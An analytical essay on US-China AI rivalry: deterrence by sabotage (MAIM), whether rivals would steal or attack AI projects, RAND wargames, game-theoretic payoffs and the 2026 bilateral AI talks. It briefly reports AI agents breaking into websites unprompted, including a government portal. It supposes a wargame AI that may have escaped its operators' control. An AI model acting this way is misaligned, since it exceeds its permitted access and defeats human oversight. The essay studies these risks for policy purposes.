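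| Attacks on other targets | Depends on the target | Very high |

A rival could easily convince the leader that it would take the first steps, but those steps would not stop a determined programme. The later steps might stop it for a while, but a nuclear-armed leader has good reason to doubt that the rival would take them. Better cybersecurity would make the first steps even less effective. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

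Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state sabotages a project to stop it, not to avenge an earlier attack. This answers the complaint that MAIM lacks MAD's guaranteed counter-attack, but not the worry about what the leader would do next. Their own example adds to that worry, because if the threat of nuclear retaliation has kept foreign hackers from taking down the American power grid, a similar threat could protect American data centres.

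They also say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who is responsible. A company that expects mysterious failures may hesitate to spend billions on a project. But the rival is supposed to use the ladder to tell the leader which activity to stop, and it cannot easily deliver that message or negotiate over it while staying anonymous. Once it takes responsibility, it loses its protection from retaliation.

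Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that other governments may come to see sabotage as self-defence. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes to force do change, but this change would require the leading country's government to accept that its own AI industry was a fair target. China and Russia seem more likely to agree to that than the United States does.

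Delaney estimates the chance of each step of the argument, assuming that the United States is heading for superintelligence alone. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect disempowerment, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM works as proposed. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 per cent of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks successfully and the United States refuses to back down.

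The second estimate looks high. Delaney counts cyberattacks and deniable sabotage as well as missiles. China might well try cyberattacks or sabotage, but MIRI's arguments suggest that it would struggle to cause a six-month delay that way. Other kinds of attack are more likely to cause such a delay, but no state has yet used them on a nuclear power's homeland to stop a weapons programme. Delaney himself expects Chinese leaders to find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin such attacks.

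If China had the breakthrough, the United States would have better means of attacking it. The United States can strike China with conventional weapons from bombers, submarines and bases in Asia, without using intercontinental missiles. But China could hit those bases in return, and it has enough nuclear weapons to make any such attack a grave risk. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a foreign AI project, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

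### Would the threat make the leader stop?

Rehman and colleagues argue that the leading state might go ahead even if it believes the rival's threat of sabotage, because it would also lose the project by giving it up.

Suppose success is worth 10 to the leader, stopping is worth 0, and failure loses it only 1 in wasted spending. The leader should then continue unless it thinks the sabotage has a better than 91 per cent chance of working, and few saboteurs could promise that. If wider attacks raise the total loss from failure to 10, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. MIRI similarly argues, without numbers, that delay alone is a weak threat to a state that hopes for world dominance or fears domination by someone else. The rival would therefore have to threaten punishment beyond the project, which is much more likely to lead to war.

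Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leader has other choices besides racing and giving up. A rival could object to fully automated research but tolerate slower methods, which would leave the leader with a valuable AI industry. In the example, if the slower route is worth 4, the leader should take it once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 55 per cent, even if a failed project loses only the money spent on it. This is probably their best reply. It also makes MAIM look less like nuclear deterrence and more like a bargain with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it. The leader would need to believe that the rival accepted the same limits and would not ask for more later.

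They add that a leading state which fortifies its project and refuses to talk would at least reveal its intentions. It might, but a frightened state could do the same things as an aggressive one. A state that has just suffered several acts of sabotage has good reason to protect its data centres, whatever it plans to do with its AI.

### Earlier limits or stronger defences

MIRI proposes keeping deterrence but setting the threshold much earlier. States would limit the production of advanced chips, or the amount of computing power in one place, so that nobody came near superintelligence. Outsiders can monitor chip factories and large data centres far more easily than they can judge what an AI model can do, and an attacker would have time to respond. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

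The proposal is weak because ordinary businesses use the same factories and data centres. A government would have to threaten an attack over equipment that also runs banks and online shops, years before any obvious danger, and few opponents would believe the threat. Such limits would make more sense as the terms of a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this position, saying that the inspections they want could support earlier limits if automated research turned out to be too late a warning.

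Others would rather make attacks pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to keep operating through it. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening AI facilities, along with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace held because each side knew that a first strike would not save it from retaliation, whereas under MAIM both sides would keep a first strike ready.

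MAIM's supporters, by contrast, want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that others could take for a drastic escalation, because a closed and heavily defended race would invite panic. Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters might also put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. But leaving projects exposed gives a rival little leverage if an attack would gain it only a few months, and weak computer security would let in thieves as well as inspectors. Much of the fear that Hendrycks and Khoja describe comes from secrecy, and a state can protect its data centres without hiding them. For example, spare capacity on three continents would make an attack less useful even if the leading state let foreign inspectors count every chip.

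## What do officials and strategists choose when they work through the scenario?

No government has said publicly how it would respond to a foreign breakthrough in AI. Researchers have tried to find out by asking experts and former officials to role-play a government, building mathematical models, and writing detailed scenarios.

### Cyber Surprise

The most relevant exercise is RAND's Cyber Surprise, published in March 2026, because it puts Americans in the position of the rival. RAND ran it six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes what happened.

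American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which automates software engineering and can find and repair flaws in code. American spies start to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks because the system is repairing the flaws they relied on. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Other attacks cripple networks in Taiwan as a typhoon approaches, which puts chip production at risk. The evidence suggests that Beijing ordered the attacks but does not prove it. LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else may be taking advantage of the confusion.

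Many players wanted to respond aggressively, by sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the access they still had to Chinese networks. Others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. The article suggests that sabotage had more support than theft, though it gives no vote count.

Several players talked about having to use their access to Chinese networks or lose it. This explains their hurry but not their preference for sabotage, because theft requires the same access. They may have preferred sabotage because of what LING MAO was doing. A stolen copy could have helped repair American software but would not have reopened the Chinese networks that American spies had lost.

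The possibility that LING MAO was out of control is also a reason not to steal it, since the thief might be unable to control it either. If China had lost control, it might have welcomed help shutting the system down, and sabotage without its consent could have been a serious mistake. RAND later included Cyber Surprise in a study of loss of control over AI that drew on 26 games in five scenarios.

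The players were reacting to an attack on their country, possibly by China, as well as to the breakthrough, so some of them may have seen sabotage as self-defence. A committee that had learned only that LING MAO existed might have been calmer.

The players made these choices without reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do or how close American companies were to an equivalent. If an American company had been a month away from one, neither sabotage nor theft would have gained much. Their willingness to act anyway fits Debs and Monteiro's argument that a state needs little evidence when it expects to lose little by attacking. The players repeatedly called for plans that a government could write before such a crisis.

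Something a little like the scenario happened the following month with the countries reversed. Anthropic announced its flaw-finding model Mythos and withheld it from the public, which put China in roughly the same position as RAND's players. No public evidence has emerged that China tried to sabotage Mythos, although covert sabotage might well stay secret. But China had less reason to panic than the players did, because no wave of unexplained attacks on its economy accompanied the announcement.

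### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots, an earlier exercise that RAND also ran six times, dealt with a Chinese plan rather than a Chinese breakthrough. Participants first heard that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted help from the government. Their staffs presented possible courses of action, and the participants discussed what to recommend to the president.

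Much of the discussion was about building up American capability. Participants often favoured investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give American laboratories access to proprietary or even classified data. They also considered action to counter China's progress, but RAND's summary does not mention theft. China had a budget and a deadline for AGI but had not yet built it, so there would have been little to steal.

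Participants disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first state to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures to act in time. They also took more seriously the options that might help American AI while making a crisis with China more dangerous. Those more worried about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had the same briefing, so an actual president might get quite different advice depending on which advisers were present.

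The $200 billion plan would probably cause less alarm today, because it is less than a third of what the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026.

The two exercises suggest that Americans would respond to a Chinese AI plan mostly by building, and would consider sabotage more seriously once a Chinese system was harming them. This is a guess, because the exercises also differed in other ways, including the options that players discussed.

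### Games about attack

RAND's newer game, Breakwater, is directly about preventive attack. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the designers wanted to know when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks, military force or other means beyond normal peacetime statecraft to slow each other down, and how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks that players will take. The attacker could be the state in front, trying to secure its lead, or the state behind.

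The designers do not list theft among the actions, perhaps because states routinely spy on one another in peacetime. Breakwater could therefore reveal a lot about when players attack without showing whether they would rather steal. RAND describes its lessons from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

In another set of games, the designers decided in advance that China would attack. RAND ran seven two-hour sessions of its Societal Warfare scenario between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI taking their jobs and their fears about its safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players, acting as American policymakers, had trouble telling protest apart from foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond.

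These games don't show whether China would choose such a campaign, but they suggest a way to carry one out. Even if Mueller is right that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, a state that encouraged arson during genuine protests might hide its role for some time. The arson would probably do much less damage than a missile strike, however.

In July 2026, members of two House committees took part in an exercise set during a 2027 crisis over Taiwan, with an AI agent playing China. *Red Kraken*, a report on the exercise by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the agent targeted the contractors that move supplies for the American armed forces. When the American side kept trying to defend too many things at once, the agent attacked the AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, and corrupted the data behind it. This supports the view that AI systems would be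 natural targets once a war over Taiwan seemed close. According to a press release carried by EIN Presswire, the committees wanted to examine what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos. The members did not have to consider whether China would build that AI or steal it.

### What the models leave out

RAND researchers have also studied the race with game theory. In the basic model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. Neither country can steal from the other or attack it.

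Theft can still affect the result through B. In a simplified version of the model, suppose that acceleration raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to p, but adds risks that cost it r. The country should accelerate if

(p − 0.5) × (A − B) > r

With p at 0.75, A at 10 and B at 2, acceleration is worth 2 before subtracting r for the risks. If the country can count on stealing most of what it would miss by coming second, B might rise to 8, and acceleration would be worth only 0.5. If r is 1, the country would race in the first case but not in the second. Easy theft can therefore weaken the incentive to race, provided the stolen technology arrives before the leader can use its advantage.

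Abraham and colleagues conclude more broadly that countries are more likely to race when they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks. When the advantage does not outweigh the risks, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include attack. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma played once between the United States and China. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI, and finds that each makes the competition less stable.

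In many repeated games, players cooperate because they can punish a cheat in the next round. That may not hold in an AGI race, where one breakthrough could leave the loser unable to retaliate. Root finds more room for cooperation when he includes risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

His summary describes sabotage and preemptive strikes but does not mention theft. This could matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose both countries have AI worth 6. Sabotage reduces the other country's AI by 3, while theft raises the thief's AI by 2 without reducing the other country's. Each country's payoff is the value of its own AI plus its lead over the other (negative if it is behind), minus 1 for each act of sabotage or theft. The table gives one country's payoff for each combination.

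| Its own move | The other does nothing | The other sabotages | The other steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Sabotage | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Steal | 9 | 3 | 7 |

The model predicts that both countries will sabotage if their only other option is to do nothing. Each then gets 2, although each would get 6 if both did nothing. Adding theft as a third option changes the prediction to both stealing, because theft gives a country 1 more than sabotage whatever the other does.

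If the countries value the gap more than twice as much as their own AI, sabotage is again the better choice. The example leaves out retaliation, which would probably make sabotage less attractive. So Root's model reasonably explains why two suspicious states might sabotage each other if they could not steal, but it cannot show that they would choose sabotage over theft.

### Advice to intervene early and steal late

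In *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers both attack and theft. He divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. His advice to Washington addresses the two middle phases. He wants officials to rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to act. If China reaches AGI first, he wants the United States to be ready to steal the technology or reverse engineer it.

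This order makes sense for a state that wants the technology. Before China succeeds there may be little worth stealing, and afterwards an attack might come too late. Stokes recommends preparing for theft but only testing intervention, which could mean many things short of force.

Stokes acknowledges that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI does not arrive at a clear moment or if other states cannot observe it. A president could then order sabotage to stop a system that already existed, or wait to steal one that China had already used against the United States.

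Stokes doubts that such a moment would decide everything. He argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military power and influence, and might sometimes fail to do so. If he is right, the state without AGI would have more time than the players in Cyber Surprise thought they had, and so a better chance of gaining something from theft. He also recommends talks with China that cover AGI, along with a better system for tracking its progress.

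Other strategists have called for preparation without saying what the response should be. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, urged senators to think through what the government would do if China unexpectedly got ahead.

### A forecast of theft and retaliation

In the best-known scenario of an AI race, the rival steals the leader's model and the leader attacks the rival. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In 2026 China brings its best researchers together and concentrates its computing power in one secure zone. Its intelligence agencies want OpenBrain's model weights but have to decide when to steal them. Taking the current model may raise an alarm that keeps them from stealing a better one later, but OpenBrain's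 security may improve if they wait.

China waits for a better model and steals it in February 2027. OpenBrain detects the theft and tells the White House. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little immediate damage because China has cut its computers off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

The theft does not close the gap for long, because OpenBrain has more computing power and keeps improving its AI, while China has too small a share of the world's chips to keep up. Some in the Communist Party start to argue for action against Taiwan, whose factories supply the American companies, so the theft only delays the pressure to attack.

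Most of this story matches the record of earlier thefts. A stolen computer design soon went out of date, and the United States responded to Soviet theft in the 1980s with sabotage, in the form of faulty goods. But retaliation comes faster in the story than it has in practice. Earlier victims usually found out too late to do much, and Washington has so far responded to the alleged distillation of American models with memos, warnings and a proposed law. The theft of a frontier model's weights would be more serious and might get a stronger response.

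*AI 2027* states predictive accuracy as its goal, which is unusual in this literature. Its story is roughly the single path judged most likely, though its median date for AGI was somewhat later. Even the most likely path can be improbable if it has many steps. If each of four steps had a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have about a 24 per cent chance. The predicted theft could well happen without the predicted retaliation.

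### How much can role-players show?

Rich Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, writes that the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". Girven hopes to identify the decisions and plans that a government might need, and the games seem well suited to that. In them, for example, experienced people have quickly noticed how little they know about foreign AI.

These games are weaker evidence of what a government would do, because the players don't face the consequences of their choices. President Kennedy talked about attacking China's nuclear programme but never ordered it, and President Johnson's advisers decided against it. Players who recommend sabotage may only be talking, as Kennedy was. But players also don't feel the fear that could push a real government into acting rashly, so games don't necessarily exaggerate the danger.

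Six runs of a game are also too few to separate the effect of the scenario from the personalities of the players. Intelligence Rising, a game about possible futures of AI, has been played more often. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that facilitators oversaw over four years, and concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. But these conclusions rest on patterns that the facilitators noticed, and the games were not a controlled test.

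Some researchers use war games as experiments. Booth and Reddie describe in War on the Rocks how their team designs games to produce large amounts of data on questions where real cases are scarce, such as how low-yield nuclear weapons affect escalation. The same method could test the choice between attack and theft. Researchers could present hundreds of groups with the same foreign breakthrough, give only half of them the option to steal it, and compare how often each half attacked.

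Even that experiment's results would depend on who played. Cyber Surprise is useful evidence about an American response to a Chinese breakthrough because former American officials played their own side. No equally good evidence exists about a Chinese response to an American breakthrough. An American who plays China, or an AI agent trained on published research, mostly shows what outsiders expect China to do, and Chinese officials and officers would normally keep their own exercises secret. The conduct of Chinese companies and intelligence services is better evidence of what China would probably choose than any of these games. So far they have copied a great deal, and there is no known case of them attacking an American AI project.

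## Does the chance to steal make an attack less likely?

A rival that can copy a breakthrough has less to gain by destroying it. If that is partly why China has copied American AI rather than attacked it, a leading state that stops theft may protect its lead but make an attack more likely. Some writers on AI strategy worry about this. Others think leaving a powerful technology within reach of thieves would be far more dangerous.

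### A worked example

A simple comparison can show when a rival would switch from theft to attack. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose keeping pace with the leader is worth 80 to the rival, living with a foreign monopoly is worth 20, and a war reduces the rival's payoff by 500. Attempting theft reduces the payoff by 2 and works half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 48. A strike works 60 per cent of the time, so without the risk of war its expected payoff would be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. That is 8 more than theft, so the strike is the better choice only if the chance of war is below 8 ÷ 500, or 1.6 per cent.

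| Value of a foreign monopoly | Chance that theft works | Theft yields | Strike yields, before the risk of war | Strike is better if the chance of war is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 48 | 56 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 24 | 56 | 6.4% |
| −400 | 50% | −162 | −112 | 10% |
| −400 | 10% | −354 | −112 | 48.4% |

In the second row, the leader has improved its security, so theft works only one time in ten. Because the alternative to a strike is now worse, the rival will accept four times the risk of war, even though the strike itself is no better than before.

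In the third row, security is weak again, but the rival expects a foreign monopoly to be almost as bad as a war. Failure would be so bad that the rival cares mainly about which option is more likely to work, and the strike's chance of success, which is ten percentage points higher, is worth an extra 48. In the last row, the rival fears a monopoly just as much and theft rarely works, so it would strike even if it put the chance of war at nearly 50%.

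Better security is therefore much more dangerous when the rival is already frightened. If a strike carried a 20 per cent chance of war, the rival would attack only in the case shown in the last row. A government that merely dislikes the leader's monopoly would tolerate it, however good the leader's security was.

The example gives the rival the same 80 whether both states end up with the technology or neither does. It also treats a successful strike as permanent, although the leading state might replace its lost chips within a year. Both simplifications probably make a strike look more attractive than it is. The example also assumes that the rival has no other way to keep pace and that theft carries no risk of war.

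The example also assumes the rival chooses only once. If it had time for both, and a failed theft didn't ruin its chance to strike, it should steal first in all four rows. After a failed theft, it would strike if the chance of war was below 7.2 per cent in the first two rows, or 57.6 per cent in the last two. With better security, the rival would face this second decision nine times in ten instead of half the time, but those limits would stay the same.

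### Security against stability

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman describe the choice in the last two rows as a dilemma for the United States. They borrow two assumptions from people who want America to race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to protect their own survival. They examine what would follow from these assumptions without defending them.

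China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their nuclear deterrents, and so to their existence. If they could spy on the project successfully, they might keep pace with it, leaving the United States without the lead it had paid for. If they couldn't, they might attack. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might hope to limit the war by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones.

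They see three ways the United States might avoid a serious risk of war, and reject them all. Its rivals might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but rivals can watch energy use, building work, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but the race would then have to be very close, leaving the United States no time for safety.

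Guarding the project against theft could also make it easier to attack. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that the simplest way for a national AI project to protect its weights would be to keep them in purpose-built, fortress-like data centres. Katzke and Futerman point out that such extreme security would probably concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage. If this raised the strike's chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent, the limit in the second row of the table would rise from 6.4 to 8.8 per cent. Isolated networks and close surveillance of staff would also be expensive and might put off talented researchers.

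The dilemma is real if one accepts its assumptions, but it is less clear-cut than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Espionage can partly succeed, since a rival that fails to get the weights may still learn useful methods. China has stayed about seven months behind the United States without any proven theft of weights, so blocking that theft would not leave an attack as its only option. A leader can also guard weights without keeping everything in one place. *AI Security Priorities* treats confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights and data while a model is running, as a high priority. In principle, a company could use such hardware at many sites.

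Some supporters of MAIM seem to accept the argument about stability. The reader who replied to Wildeford and Delaney, apparently one of the theory's authors, called the theft of weights "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between states. He wanted states to stay vulnerable to one another, and said that one development that could upset this was projects becoming harder to spy on or steal from. On that view, some theft helps keep the peace.

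The same reasoning applies if China is ahead. If a Chinese laboratory that had been publishing its weights suddenly stopped, the United States would lose its easiest way to keep pace and might take the change as a sign of a breakthrough.

### The case for keeping thieves out

Security weak enough to let a rival steal the leader's weights also lets other governments, criminals and dissatisfied employees steal them, and any thief may lose control of its copy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that if AI systems skilled in hacking or virology spread widely, they would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A thief can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards. The risk of spread is probably the best reason not to rely on theft to keep the peace, because the harm doesn't depend on how the rival feels about the leader.

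A related worry is who ends up developing the technology. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* argues that good protection makes it less likely that incautious groups will get powerful AI by hacking more careful ones. A thief may not fully understand a model it didn't build, and may be in more of a hurry than the original developer.

Theft may also intensify the race. In "Lock Down the Labs", an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that a rival could match trillions of dollars of investment by stealing one file. A leader that lost its lead this way might speed up in response. But a state that can count on stealing the technology later has less reason to race for it now, as a simplified version of the RAND model suggested.

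Theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers take the most risks when they are hostile to one another, know how far their competitors have got, and are nearly level. Theft would tend to bring about all three conditions. But in a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, close races are sometimes safer than uneven ones, because a competitor that is far behind may see no way to win except by neglecting safety.

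A state whose secrets are safe could use its lead to test its systems more carefully. President Trump's position gives this some support. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), he has repeatedly refused to slow American AI, arguing that this could help China get ahead. He told CBS News that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want to put the United States "in a deep second position". Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead has made it easier for him to approve talks with China.

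But a government that feels safe enough to talk won't necessarily slow down, and competing companies may not either. The leader also has to know it is ahead. If both sides hid their progress perfectly, each might assume the other was level or in front, and neither would feel able to wait. It might be safest to keep methods and weights secret while letting others see roughly how far a project has got.

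### Spying, provocation and time

Theft and attack also affect each other in ways that have little to do with which would benefit the rival more. Spying can calm a rival by showing that a threat is exaggerated. American satellites and a Soviet colonel showed that the supposed missile gap did not exist, and a Chinese spy in an American laboratory might likewise report that a rumoured superintelligence was only a better chatbot. But the spy would also learn which buildings, power lines and people the project depended on, and the rival could later use that information to target missiles.

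The leader can't easily tell what an intruder in its network wants. Ben Buchanan, whose classification of cyberattacks Belfield borrowed, has called this the cybersecurity dilemma. A state may break into foreign networks only to learn about threats, but the intrusion looks the same as preparation for an attack. A leader that mistook a thief for a saboteur might respond as though the rival had planned an attack.

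A theft could also provoke the leader if the leader recognises it. If theft carries a 1 per cent chance of war, its value in the first row falls from 48 to 43, and the limit for a strike rises from 1.6 to 2.6 per cent, so a strike still has to be almost as safe as theft.

The leader might respond to a theft with an attack, not just sanctions or arrests. Burdette and Demelash saw the wish to preserve a monopoly as the more likely motive for an attack, and a successful theft is one way to lose a monopoly. Easy theft could therefore make the rival less likely to attack but the leader more likely to. The leader would be most tempted to attack after the theft but before the thief got its copy working. A leader that discovered the theft after that, as most victims have, would have little of its monopoly left to protect.

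Theft may also take more time than the rival thinks it has. Its spies must find the weights and copy a very large file without raising an alarm, and its engineers must then get the model running. A government's choice can depend on how much time it thinks it has, as the players' choices did in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise.

If a stolen copy arrived late enough to be worth 50 instead of 80, theft in the first row would yield 33, and the limit for a strike would rise to 4.6 per cent. Time pressure doesn't always favour an attack, though, because a rival already inside a laboratory's network can copy files as soon as it can damage them. A rival is most likely to attack for lack of time if it has missiles ready but no spies in place.

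### What could the leader change?

A leader that improves its security can try to offset the effect on its rival. The next table starts from the worst case in the example, where theft works 10 per cent of the time and a monopoly is worth −400. The assumed effects are invented too.

| Leader's policy | Assumed effect | Strike is better if the chance of war is below |
|---|---|---|
| Better security alone | None | 48.4% |
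| Threats against thieves | Theft costs 22, not 2 | 52.4% |
| Promises of restraint | Rival sees an even chance of −400 or 20 | 27.4% |
| Protection from strikes | Strike works 30% of the time, not 60% | 19.6% |
| Restraint and protection | Both of the above | 11.2% |

Threats to punish theft discourage it, much as better security does, but on their own they make a strike more attractive by comparison. A state can still make such threats, but it should threaten at least as severe a punishment for an attack. If a strike also lowered the rival's payoff by an extra 20, the limit would return to 48.4 per cent. *AI Security Priorities* put a national strategy to deter both theft and sabotage first on its list. The strategy's effect on stability would depend partly on whether a rival could tell that sabotage would bring the harsher response.

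A state can try to reduce its rival's fear by promising restraint, which Patell and Guest define as a decision not to threaten an adversary's survival even with AI that would make this easy. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, they look for ways to make such a promise believable and find that most of the usual ones are weak.

A state can try to show good faith by spending money or giving something up in advance. But a state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would do the same, since it would have even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it was strong enough. Public promises put a government's reputation at risk, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and an overwhelmingly powerful state may not care what others think. Its leaders or their aims may also change. These are forms of the commitment problem, which AI makes worse because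 a penalty that looks huge today could be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

Patell and Guest find more promise in penalties that grow with the stakes. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if America attacked an adversary. They admit that this is far outside normal policy. The United States might also be able to take the chips back by force. Any model weights on those chips might be easier to steal, which could reassure the rival further but would make the plan even harder for Washington to accept.

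The more ordinary proposals would change how the American government and American AI companies work. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and close the loopholes that let a president delay telling it about covert operations. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. A rival would have trouble checking the developers' measure, because it would have to confirm that the known models refused to help with an attack, that nobody had retrained them, and that no secret model existed.

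Perfect security would make the leader's promise of restraint harder to verify, because a spy inside the laboratory might be the rival's best evidence that the promise was real. The leader could invite inspectors instead, but they might learn how to build the system as well as what it does.

Patell and Guest claim only that restraint deserves comparison with the other policies, not that it is the best one. A promise can help even if it doesn't remove all of the rival's fear. In the table, the limit falls by more than 20 percentage points even though the rival still thinks a disaster is as likely as not.

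Protection from strikes has the largest effect of any single policy in the table, though this partly reflects the numbers chosen. It is also half of the AGI Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose. The other half is for the United States to develop ways to counter whatever military abilities an adversary gets from AI. They do not present the strategy as a way to win or slow the race.

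The second half of their plan would help most if the United States were the rival. A country that could defend itself against a foreign AI would have less to fear from a foreign monopoly, so in the example the −400 would move closer to 20. It would then have less reason to attack or steal. The plan also doesn't require an adversary to believe any promise, though building the defences would take time and might alarm others in the meantime.

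Sharing the benefits of AI, such as cheap medicines, is less useful when the rival fears losing its independence. If sharing raised the value of a peaceful monopoly to the rival from 20 to 60, the limit in the second row of the first table would fall from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent. But for a rival that still saw an even chance of −400, the limit would fall only from 27.4 to 25.4 per cent.

### Could both states hold back?

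Katzke and Futerman argue that neither state should build superintelligence. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and reject the usual view that it is a prisoner's dilemma.

In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability r should hold back if 10r > 2r + (1 − r), or r > 1/9. If the real payoffs were similar, even inspections that were far from perfect could give each state enough confidence to hold back.

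This result depends largely on the payoffs chosen, however. A government that valued winning alone at 12 would race no matter what it expected the other to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman give winning a low value because of the dangers of war, of losing control of the system, and of giving a few people at home too much power. A leader who took those dangers less seriously would value winning more.

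They also concede that inspections are a common obstacle to arms control. Citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, they explain that an inspector must see enough to detect cheating but not so much that the inspected state becomes less secure. They think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to check than limits on AI in general, because the project would need unusually large data centres that are already visible from outside. This advantage could disappear if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

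### The American and Chinese talks since September 2026

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said before the next round of talks that they were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, and let each side warn the other of serious incidents.

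It isn't clear whether the channel would cover theft. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an incident and whether a stolen model would count as one. If a stolen model did count, the leading state could at least complain in private before it retaliated, though the thief would presumably deny the theft.

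The channel could be more useful when nobody intended an attack. OpenAI has admitted that its AI agents broke into websites on their own, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, neither government had a clear way to assure the other that the breach wasn't deliberate. A quick, honest message could prevent a mistaken reprisal. One small drawback is that a rival that trusted the channel to contain a crisis might also think a limited strike less risky. The benefit seems larger, since accidents of this kind have already happened, while nobody has yet struck a nuclear power's data centres.

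After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If both sides kept to this, it might slightly reduce the fear of a sudden automated attack, but neither has said how the other could check its compliance. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported. The details of the incident channel were still to come.

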